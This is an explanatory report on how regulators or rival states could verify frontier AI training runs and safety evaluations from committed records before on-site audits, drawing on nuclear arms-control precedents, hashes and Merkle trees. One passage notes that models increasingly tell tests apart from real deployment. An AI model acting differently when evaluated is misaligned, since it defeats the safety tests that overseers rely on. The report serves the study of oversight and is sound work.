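# Verifying frontier AI training runs and safety evaluations from shared records before an on-site audit

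## What does a verifier need to establish about a training run and its safety tests?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build most of them, and outsiders know little about how they do it beyond what the companies tell them. Verification means checking what the companies say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model.

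A verifier could check a training run and its safety tests by visiting the developer's offices and data centres, or it could ask for records first. The developer (the company or state body that trains the model) would hand over its training logs and test results in stages, and the verifier would find out how much it can establish from them before anyone travels. Parts of such a scheme exist as proposals, prototypes and legal duties, but no complete scheme is in operation.

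### How developers make a model, and what records the work leaves

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units in layers. During training, a program adjusts the strength of the connections between the units each time the model makes a mistake. These strengths, called weights, and the code to run them make up the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

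Commercial developers keep most of the training process private. Apertus, a family of language models that two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre build in the open, gives a clearer view. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Apertus models learned from 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, the team continued pre-training those models on about 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one, adding images and sound to the text.

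Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and later stages train it to answer questions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a text was in a model's training data, briefly defines the usual later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of prompts and responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems and a fixed rule scores each attempt, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics question. These later stages matter to a verifier because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from them and from extra computation at the time of use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

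Every stage of training leaves records. The Apertus team released its list of datasets with versions and licences, its code for preparing data and for training, the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs and a separate checkpoint for each main stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release for a model trained on AMD chips. Reinforcement learning leaves the least tidy record because the model generates much of the data during training. Records of this stage therefore need to include the model's answers and their scores as well as the list of problems.

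A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. It usually also holds the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Without that state, nobody can resume training exactly where it stopped. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a protocol for checking training that a customer has paid someone else to do, and it requires whoever does the training to save the weights and optimiser state at regular intervals. A training transcript is the full record of a run: the code, the settings, the random seeds (the starting values for the program's random choices), the order of the data and the checkpoints. An ordinary training log, which tracks error and speed, contains only a small part of that record.

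A verifier also needs to define carefully where a run begins. Apertus 1.5 starts from the checkpoints of Apertus 1.0, so even an accurate transcript of the newer run would leave out 15 of the roughly 19 trillion tokens used to pre-train the smaller model.

### What a safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation measures a property of a model that bears on harm. Before releasing version 1.5, the Apertus team tested by hand for harmful health advice, help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, help with offensive hacking, and several other things. Large developers run bigger versions of these tests. Testers give one version of the model a set of prompts or tasks, sometimes with tools such as a web browser, and a person or a program scores the outputs. The evaluation record is the item-by-item account of the model version, prompts, tools, outputs and scores. The percentage that a developer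 publishes leaves out nearly all of this detail.

A genuine test score can still mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict risk in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. A verifier with a set of records starts with the narrower question of whether a specific test, run on a specific model, gave the reported result.

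### Four claims to check

Someone first has to break down the question "Is the model safe?", because no file contains the answer. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims as a task in its own right, alongside choosing a verification method. Four claims cover much of what a regulator or treaty partner is likely to want to verify.

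The simplest claim to state is that the run used no more than a given number of arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is a rough guide to how capable a model may be, and it is easier to count than the ideas that went into the model. Developers may get this figure wrong without malice. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, expect competitive pressure and the experimental nature of the work to tempt developers to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made to get it working.

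Another claim to verify is that the developer did not use certain data or training methods. The forbidden data might be biological sequences, or the safety test's questions, which would let the model pass from memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out methods for overseeing large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months. It argues that such methods could support a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the latter with little computation.

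A verifier may also have to confirm that the developer deploys the same model that passed the tests. Aguirre and Millet describe how a company could deploy a different model after an auditor correctly certifies the first, and users would have no way to tell. Honest developers can cause a milder form of this problem because they keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

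The last claim is that the reported results are the results the developer obtained. This claim can fail even if no result is invented. For example, a developer could run a test of weapons knowledge four times with different prompting and report only the lowest score. The score and the record behind it would be real, but the reader would be misled. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

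Confirming that a claim is true does not show that the conduct it describes is acceptable. Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations from honest ones that admit to a violation, such as a truthful data list that includes prohibited sequences, filed in the hope that nobody reads it closely. Checking records also cannot show whether the rule itself was any good.

### Correctness and completeness

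Baker and colleagues want declarations to be "correct and complete", meaning that what the developer declared is true and that the developer left out nothing it had to declare. A declaration can easily be one without the other.

Suppose a developer trains two models in the same year but gives the verifier a log of only the first run. The log is accurate. It shows that the computation was under the limit, lists the data used, and records checkpoints that each follow from the one before. However long the verifier tests this log, it will find no errors, but the declaration is still badly incomplete because it omits the second run, which was larger and used data that the rules forbid.

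To find the second run, the verifier needs evidence from outside the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing all the traffic in and out of a data centre and later asking the developer to match its declared work to that traffic. This method covers only data centres that the verifier knows about.

The gap matters more than its size suggests because a developer can choose how to cheat. Suppose that checks on records would expose a false log 95% of the time, but the verifier would find an undeclared run only 10% of the time. A developer that wants to break the rules will keep an honest log and hide a run, so the real chance of catching it is close to 10%. Baker and colleagues make the general point that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part.

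The same distinction applies to the four claims. The claim that a particular run stayed under the limit requires only correctness, but the claim that the developer stayed under the limit also requires completeness, as does the claim that no forbidden data was used. The developer with four test results and one published score also had a completeness problem.

### Publishing, sharing and verifying

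People often use "transparency" for three different acts: a developer publishing information, a developer sharing it in confidence with a few people, and somebody checking whether it is true.

Most developers publish little about pre-training. For *What Carries Forward?* (2026), two researchers scored the public documents of 41 model releases, or groups of closely related ones, against 24 disclosure requirements. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers checked every entry. The average score was 8.9. Releases that included the weights but not the full recipe averaged 5.2, and fully open releases averaged 16.1.

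More publishing would help, but some material ought to stay private. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them, and note that companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Confidential sharing gives auditors access to records but doesn't by itself ensure that the records are true, since a developer can send a false file to a trusted auditor as easily as it can post one on a website.

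A developer might tell an outsider that the items of a certain test were not in the training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes clear that checking this answer requires access to the training data. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), rules in the EU, the United States and China already require developers to report on their own systems, but such self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

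### Hashes and commitments

A developer that shares records confidentially in stages can rewrite a record before sharing it. Two tools from computer security deal with this problem.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes, even a single comma. A verifier that receives the hash first and the file later can recompute the hash and check that the two match. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype that records such hashes during training, so that a verifier can detect later tampering with the data or the model. So far it handles only training for classification and regression on tables and images, which is far simpler than training a frontier model.

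A commitment is a published value that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. The developer publishes the commitment first and discloses the record later, when it can no longer substitute a more flattering version. The verifier can therefore pick records at random after the developer has fixed all of them. For this reason, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates capturing and committing to evidence from evaluating it, and the evaluation step draws random samples from records already committed.

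Neither tool shows that a record is true. If a developer invents a log and hashes it, a verifier can use the hash to check that the log hasn't changed since, but not that the events in it happened. A commitment to one run also doesn't reveal whether there were others.

### A company or a state on the other side

What a verifier needs to establish depends largely on who might be lying. In one setting, a regulator or private auditor examines a company. The company has secrets and commercial reasons to look good, but it is subject to a legal system it doesn't control, and its employees can complain to someone. The auditor therefore mostly expects errors, omissions and favourable presentation. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for such audits. The lowest level relies most heavily on what the company provides, and they regard it as the peak of current practice. An auditor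 could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

In the other setting, one state checks another, and each government answers for the developers on its territory. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that Beijing sees evaluations built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while an open safety pledge without external verification does little to reassure Washington. Dong answers that Cold War rivals also agreed to arms control without first trusting each other.

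A state can cheat far more effectively than a company. It can conceal a data centre, use its intelligence services to compromise the verifier's equipment and silence employees who might talk. It may also have a stronger motive, since a secret lead in AI could be worth more to a government than a good audit report is to a firm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore calls for checks that withstand a determined adversary wherever covert evasion could bring a strategic advantage. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues go further and make several worst-case assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss and that treaties may have to cover military and intelligence uses. Under those assumptions, they judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could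 be after about five years of serious effort.

Diplomacy is still far from achieving this. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Verification between states also depends on domestic reporting, because a state that cannot get reliable records from its own companies has little to show another state. The two governments are planning a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* the consultant Paul Triolo argues that both would first need domestic systems that require companies to report such incidents to them.

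### Why ask for records before a visit

Inspection is the oldest and most direct verification tool, but it is slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives as the main objection that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Other fields combine inspection with record-keeping. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites this as a precedent for requiring AI organisations to keep auditable records and hand over selected ones on request.

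Frontier training runs take months, so sharing records along the way could let a verifier raise questions while a run is still going. An inspector who comes only at the end finds finished weights that somebody may already have copied. Sharing records could also reduce the access inspectors need to the developer's facilities, but it is easy to overstate this benefit. Baker and colleagues observe that declarations of how a developer used its chips would contain its core secrets, the weights and algorithms, so training records can be more sensitive than a tour of the building. Asking for records is less intrusive only if the verifier sees small parts of them or checks them in a place where they cannot leak.

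Of the benefits of reviewing records before an audit, choosing better what to inspect probably depends least on new technology. An inspector who finds a week of checkpoints missing, or a test result without outputs, knows which machines to examine and whom to interview. The verifier does not have to treat every oddity as grounds for an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a demand that the developer temporarily pause its computing clusters, and finally partial penalties.

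## Why do copyable model weights weaken physical evidence?

Most experience of verification between rival states comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors can count, weigh, seal and sample physical objects and materials. States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that began with inspections, samples and measurements and later added seals and cameras. A seal on a uranium store lets an inspector see, months later, whether anyone has opened the store.

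Uranium and plutonium suit this treatment unusually well. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that they are rare and emit radiation, and that acquiring weapons-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Missiles are even easier to watch. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe the thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate.

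Weights have almost none of these properties, and two nuclear cases from the early 1990s show how much inspectors depended on them.

### Samples in North Korea

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, defines nuclear forensic analysis as examining a sample of material for evidence of its history. This works because nuclear processes change material in predictable ways. For example, the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more its plutonium shifts towards heavier isotopes (varieties of the same element).

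North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material in May 1992. The list included a small amount of plutonium, which North Korea said it had extracted in a single operation in 1990 from one reactor's damaged fuel rods. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from extracting it, and by July the results were inconsistent with that account. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and the waste did not match each other. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, the director general of the IAEA (1993) compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves from different pairs, whose missing partners had to exist somewhere. The analyses suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium several times and had not declared all of it.

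Samples had exposed the contradiction within months, but the inspectors could not tell from them whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, they needed the rest of the waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium itself. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but the IAEA estimated that each kilogram left about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed that an apparent waste store had been covered with earth and planted with trees, and that a building inspectors had thought was single-storey had a buried lower storey. North Korea called both sites military and refused to let inspectors take samples there, so nobody could measure how much plutonium was missing. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement. About a decade later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* still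 described the 1992 declaration as unverified.

### Records in South Africa

In South Africa, the inspectors relied much more on paper records. The country declared its nuclear material in October 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked whether the declaration was complete. To answer, the inspectors had to work out how much enriched uranium South Africa's plants could have made since the 1970s. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

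An enrichment plant sorts uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it, so the amount that goes in must equal the amount in the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, plus whatever was lost or is still in the pipes. When the team did this sum for the two enrichment plants, neither balanced. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) suggests an innocent explanation: the managers of the older plant saw little financial value in the leftovers and had no formal programme for measuring them.

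The team then examined the operating records. The rules required South Africa to keep these for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors compared electricity use, the running times of different parts of the older plant, and registers of what went in and came out. They checked random samples from the whole period and looked closely at the times when output had fluctuated. The records were consistent with one another and with the declared production. The inspectors also analysed many uranium samples and visited sites they chose themselves.

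The inspectors took care that nobody could influence the result. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, collected former inspectors' memories in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. In it, the inspector who reconstructed the older plant's output recalls making his estimate before he knew the declared figure. Specialists in several countries dated samples of the paper records, partly from the ink, and PNNL records that they all reached the same result. By September 1993 the team had examined many thousands of records and substantially reduced the discrepancy at the older plant. The IAEA judged in *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount.

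In March 1993, between the two reports, South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. The 1992 report had found no sign of missing uranium because the government had melted down the bomb cores and returned the metal to the declared stock. That report did not mention a weapons programme. Inspectors had visited a desert site where officials described a metal building as a store and workshop, and the 1993 report describes two shafts for nuclear tests at the same site. South Africa had apparently declared all its material without fully explaining its purpose. The team's leader says in the PNNL recollections that the stock was too large to be explained as fuel for a research reactor, so the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves.

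The South African case is an encouraging precedent for verifying AI training, because old operating records helped inspectors test completeness. But the inspectors could also weigh the substance those records described.

### What changes when the object is a file

When the same inspectors had finished with the records that showed which part belonged in which bomb, they trucked the records into the desert and burned them. South Africa assured them that no copies existed, but the team's leader says in the PNNL recollections that "we don't know" whether that was true.

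Copying model weights leaves less physical evidence than processing uranium does. Every copy of a weights file is identical to the original, so a verifier cannot tag one copy to distinguish it from the others, and a serial number written into the file would be copied too. Reading a file does not change it, and although the computer may log the read, the developer controls both the computer and the log. Copying also uses up no material and leaves no waste. Inspectors can compare the uranium-235 entering an enrichment plant with the amount leaving it, but the number of copies leaving a data centre has no fixed relation to anything that went in.

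A copy of a model's weights can be moved quickly. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, a little under 27 minutes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives about 1 terabyte as the total size of the weights of the top open models, which would halve the time. Either file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive.

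Destruction also loses most of its value as evidence when weights can be copied. When the South African inspectors discussed what should count as destroying a weapon component, one of their tests was that restoring it must be no faster or cheaper than redesigning or rebuilding it. Sawing up a bomb casing can meet that test, but if any copy of a deleted weights file survives, the owner can restore the model in minutes instead of repeating months of training.

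### What a hash of the weights proves

A verifier can still identify a weights file by its hash. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the two files have the same contents. If the last checkpoint of a training run, the file that safety testers loaded and the file on the servers that customers use all have the same hash, then the testers examined the weights that run produced, and customers are using the same ones.

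That conclusion depends on who computed the hashes. A developer could report the hash of the tested file while its servers run a different one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and hide the data from both. The verifier would check that the code and weights evaluated there match those used in training or deployment. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

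Even an honestly computed hash doesn't show how many copies of the weights exist, because every copy has the same hash. The verifier can use the hash to recognise a copy that someone has already found, but it doesn't help locate copies.

A hash is also a poor test of whether two files contain the same model. Changing one weight in a trillion by the smallest possible amount gives a completely different hash, but a model that nobody could tell from the original. A developer could also reorder the units within a layer, together with their connections, and the network would compute the same function from a file that looks unrelated. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two halves the file size and usually changes the model's behaviour only slightly. Different hashes therefore tell the verifier only that the files differ. The difference may still matter, since a short round of extra training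 can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons. To tell a harmless change from a dangerous one, the verifier has to compare the weights or the behaviour of the two models.

### Evidence from the machines and the training run

People who think AI agreements can be verified sensibly suggest looking for physical evidence of the training instead of the weights file. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. A cluster of that size needs power, cooling and fast connections, and Baker and colleagues propose monitoring it with power sensors and devices attached to the chips. Chip time also allows some of the arithmetic that the inspectors used in South Africa. Scher and Thiergart explain that a data centre could account for what its chips did and show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

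Model weights carry statistical traces of their training data, so a verifier can study a checkpoint somewhat as the IAEA studied plutonium. Like the plutonium, a checkpoint could contradict a declaration, for instance by showing signs of training data that the developer hadn't listed.

This reply gives the verifier physical evidence that a large run took place and some evidence of what went into it. But the equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until much more research is done. The evidence also concerns how the model was made, whereas copying a finished model needs no large cluster and leaves no new traces in its weights.

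### Information or warning

The timing of the evidence is then critical. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Daley argues that if the monitors detect a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the agreement provides information but no warning. He therefore wants chips that attest to their work during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance.

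In the North Korean case, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection nine months after the first declaration, and the waste was presumably still in the ground then. A verifier of AI training has less time. Suppose a run lasts 90 days, the developer hands over records every 30 days, and the verifier needs ten days to spot a problem and another ten to get an answer to its questions. If the developer starts using forbidden data on day 31, the evidence arrives on day 60 and the verifier can demand a halt on day 80. If the developer waits until day 61, the evidence arrives on day 90, when the model is finished. With weekly records, the verifier would receive evidence of the later violation on day 63 and could demand a halt on day 83.

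Halting a training run before it finishes still leaves a checkpoint that is as easy to copy as the final weights. By day 80 of a steady 90-day run, the developer has done eight-ninths of the computation, so somebody with a copy of the latest checkpoint could finish training elsewhere with the remaining ninth. A warning is most useful early in the run, when the checkpoint is still far from the finished model.

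Daley's point implies that physical evidence is more useful the earlier it appears. Power use and chip activity are visible from the first day of training, so they can give warning if someone is watching and has the authority to respond. Traces in the weights appear only as training proceeds, and a verifier that receives only the final checkpoint will find them too late to stop anything.

His argument is weaker when the aim is not to stop a training run. A regulator that wants to know whether a company tested the model it sells can still act on the answer after release, and the prospect of a fine for false records gives developers a reason to keep accurate ones. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not suit rules that rely mainly on legal liability or company reporting. Late evidence is a much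 more serious problem for a ban on creating a certain kind of model.

### Deletion and secure storage

If a verifier discovers a forbidden model too late to prevent its training, supervised deletion may not prove that every copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training puts many copies of the weights on different chips, and someone may move other copies elsewhere before surveillance begins. Even a state that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it to its rivals.

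A verifier can establish the narrower fact that one machine no longer holds the weights. It could send the machine enough random data to fill its memory and then ask for the data back. A machine that returns all the data had no room to keep the weights as well. This assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the machine has, and that the machine cannot store the weights elsewhere during the test.

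Encryption could in principle make deletion easier to check. If the weights are only ever readable inside sealed chips, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless. But the verifier then has to be sure that nobody copied the key, which is far smaller than the weights and even easier to move. The verifier also has to trust the chips, and Scher and Thiergart's doubts about existing hardware apply here too.

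The alternative is to stop copies from leaving the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining strong security to keep the weights inside with close monitoring of what happens there. Inspectors could then watch one building, as they did at Votkinsk, instead of searching a country for files. The security would have to be in place before the first checkpoint existed. Ordinary security protects a company's weights from outsiders, but this security would also have to stop the owner, who may want to take a copy out with help from the people who run the building.

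Limiting the data centre's outgoing connection would help by slowing any attempt to copy the weights out. Scher and Thiergart propose such limits for another purpose, to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together while still letting them answer users in text. At one megabit a second, the 2-terabyte file from the earlier example would take about 185 days to send, though the link could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. But someone could still carry the weights out on a drive the size of a phone, which would be harder to find than the missiles that inspectors at Votkinsk looked for in trucks.

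Once a copy of the weights may have escaped, governments have to monitor the chips that could run the model. Barnett describes looking for forbidden work, such as weapons development, or checking that chips run only approved models. Because a few chips may be enough to run the model, governments would have to find and monitor small clusters that a rule on training could safely exempt. As a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm it, but this would also stop all the useful work those chips were doing. Barnett concludes that not training a catastrophically dangerous model would be far cheaper than containing one afterwards.

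## How can records be committed first and disclosed in stages?

Under nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side declared what it had and the other side then chose what to check, an order that also suits training records. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which Americans watched trucks at Votkinsk, gave both countries three years to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles (Reagan Library, 1987). According to the US government's International Information Programs, inspectors visited every declared facility during a 90-day baseline period to confirm the data. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

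Those quotas add up to 185 inspections per side. American teams made 851 inspections in all, and teams from the Soviet Union and its successor states made 540, so most inspections were of other kinds, such as baseline visits. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the short-notice teams could go only to sites the treaty designated. To find missiles hidden elsewhere, the two sides had to rely on satellites and other remote sensing.

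New START, which entered into force in 2011, combined records and visits in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes an extensive database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of the weapons, which each side could confirm by inspection. The two sides exchanged this data twice a year, and a State Department presentation lists 43 types of notification for events between exchanges, such as missile movements and flight tests. Visits were much rarer, with each side limited to 18 a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Both sides used their full quota in the first year, and a later State Department update counts more than 2,200 notifications.

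One New START procedure illustrates staged disclosure on a small scale. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the two sides exchanged lists of the number of warheads on each missile. During a visit, the inspectors picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The host had given its figures before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose, and the inspectors learned little from the visit beyond that missile's warhead count.

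### Reporting on oneself and being checked

Many arms control agreements have no inspectors. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) uses a database from Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. Under "verified compliance", an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states say. Under "demonstrated compliance", states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. The two lower levels are agreements that only provide for consultation and agreements with no oversight, which make up nearly 40% of the total.

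The same database holds 99 mechanisms for verified compliance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find them in 33 treaties, while *Who Watches*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31. Both figures are about a quarter of the 128 agreements, which leaves roughly a third for demonstrated compliance and consultation together. "Independent" is also used loosely here. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, the inspectors came from the other party, which was independent of the inspected state but hardly neutral.

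A developer that sends its regulator an unchecked training log is demonstrating compliance, whether or not it hashed the log first. This becomes verified compliance when someone outside the company can demand the underlying records and test them.

INF and New START also had unusually intensive verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, using weights they chose themselves. START I, an earlier treaty, scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and INF at 53.7. Wan and colleagues attribute these scores largely to politics, because the two superpowers had equal reason and equal ability to demand checks from each other. A small state facing a large one, or a company facing a regulator, lacks that symmetry. INF collapsed in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

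### An escrow for a secret declaration

Treaty declarations have a serious drawback for the side that makes them, because it must hand over the whole list at the start. American negotiators wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites and weapons, but North Korea had reason to fear that the United States would use the list to choose targets if the talks failed. In 2019, Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed a way for North Korea to commit to the whole declaration at once and reveal it in stages.

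North Korea would first write a complete declaration of its sites and what each one holds. It would then use the declaration to compute a single value of 256 or 512 bits, short enough for a diplomat to carry on a piece of paper. It would hand over only that value, so the sites would still be secret. It would also agree to freeze production and not to move items between sites, and satellites could watch for such movement.

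As the talks progressed, North Korea would open one entry at a time. The outer layer of each entry gives the location, type and status of a site. The inner layer, which North Korea could keep closed until just before an inspection, gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The Americans would check that the opened entry belonged to the original declaration, visit the site, compare what they found with the entry, and tag the items so that nobody could present them again somewhere else. Each successful inspection would give them more reason to believe the entries that were still closed.

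How much the disclosed entries reveal about the rest depends on who chooses which site to disclose next. Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to prefer its own order, perhaps starting with sites that foreign intelligence already knows. Accepting that order may be necessary to get North Korea to take part at all. But a state that controls the order can leave its false entries until last, so a long run of accurate disclosures would reveal little about the remaining entries.

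Checking that a declaration is complete takes an extra step. If American intelligence suspected a site that North Korea had not yet disclosed, the Americans would name its coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether the site was in its declaration. If it was, inspectors could wait for its turn to be disclosed. If it wasn't, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. The escrow stops a state from adding a site to its declaration after someone else has found it, but it doesn't find hidden sites.

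### Salted hashes and hash trees

A plain hash can reveal the record it is supposed to hide. Suppose a developer commits to a test score by publishing the hash of a whole-number percentage. There are only 101 possible scores, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number, called a salt, to the record before hashing it. An outsider would then have to guess the salt as well as the score. The developer reveals the salt only when it opens the record.

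Philippe and colleagues put two random numbers into each entry. One comes from the host and serves as the salt. The other comes from the inspectors and shows that the host computed the commitment after receiving that number, so the host cannot pass off an old declaration as a new one.

Hashing a whole declaration at once would force the developer to reveal all of it or nothing. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes it possible to open one record and keep the others closed. Suppose a training run uses a million batches of data, a batch being the group of examples that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The developer salts and hashes each batch, which gives a million hashes. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

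parent = H(left hash, right hash)

The developer hashes the hashes in pairs, which halves their number, and repeats the step until one hash is left. For a million batches, this takes 20 rounds, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576. A fixed dummy value fills the places left over. The last hash is the root of the tree, and the developer gives it to the verifier as its commitment to all the batches.

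Months later, the verifier asks for batch 637,412. The developer hands over the batch, its salt and 20 hashes from the tree, one for each level. The verifier hashes the batch with its salt, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes and hashes the pair, then repeats this step with each remaining hash. If the final result matches the root the verifier already holds, the batch belongs to the committed set. At each level, whether the verifier's result goes on the left or the right of the pair gives one binary digit of the batch's number, so the proof also fixes the batch's place in the training order.

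With 256-bit hashes, the 20 hashes in a proof take up 640 bytes, while a list of all one million hashes would take up 32 megabytes. Doubling the number of batches adds one hash to each proof. The other batches stay hidden because the verifier sees only hashes that depend on their salts.

To cheat, the developer would need two different batches with the same hash, one to commit to and one to show. For a sound 256-bit hash function, finding them takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need around ten trillion years. Hash functions sometimes turn out to be unsound, and researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each side choose a function it trusts and combining the two, so that the commitment holds if either function is sound.

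AI verifiers could also borrow the layout of their North Korean tree, which gives every point on a grid over the country its own place, whether or not there is a site there. North Korea could therefore prove that it had declared nothing at a certain point without revealing anything about neighbouring points. At a resolution of one minute of latitude and longitude, the grid has 151,200 points for an expected 100 to 200 sites.

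A developer could similarly commit to a record of what each chip did in each hour. If 10,000 chips run for 90 days, there are 21.6 million chip-hours, and a tree with 25 levels has room for an entry for each. The verifier could ask what a particular chip was doing in a particular hour, and the developer would have to open the entry it had already committed to, even if the entry was "idle". The developer could still lie in an entry or leave out chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

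### Choosing what to open after the commitment

Suppose the developer has put forbidden data into 1% of its million batches. If it knows in advance that the verifier will open the first batch of each day, it can keep those batches clean. But if the verifier waits until it has the root and then picks 300 batches at random, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of opening at least one that contains forbidden data. The developer cannot swap the chosen batches for clean ones, because the substitutes would not match the root.

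The size of the run hardly affects this result, and opening 300 random batches out of ten million would work almost as well. The share of forbidden batches matters a great deal. If the developer confines the forbidden data to one batch in a thousand, a verifier that opens 300 batches has only a 26% chance of finding any, and it needs to open about 3,000 to get back to 95%. If only one batch is forbidden, it would have to open 950,000 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises forbidden data when it sees it.

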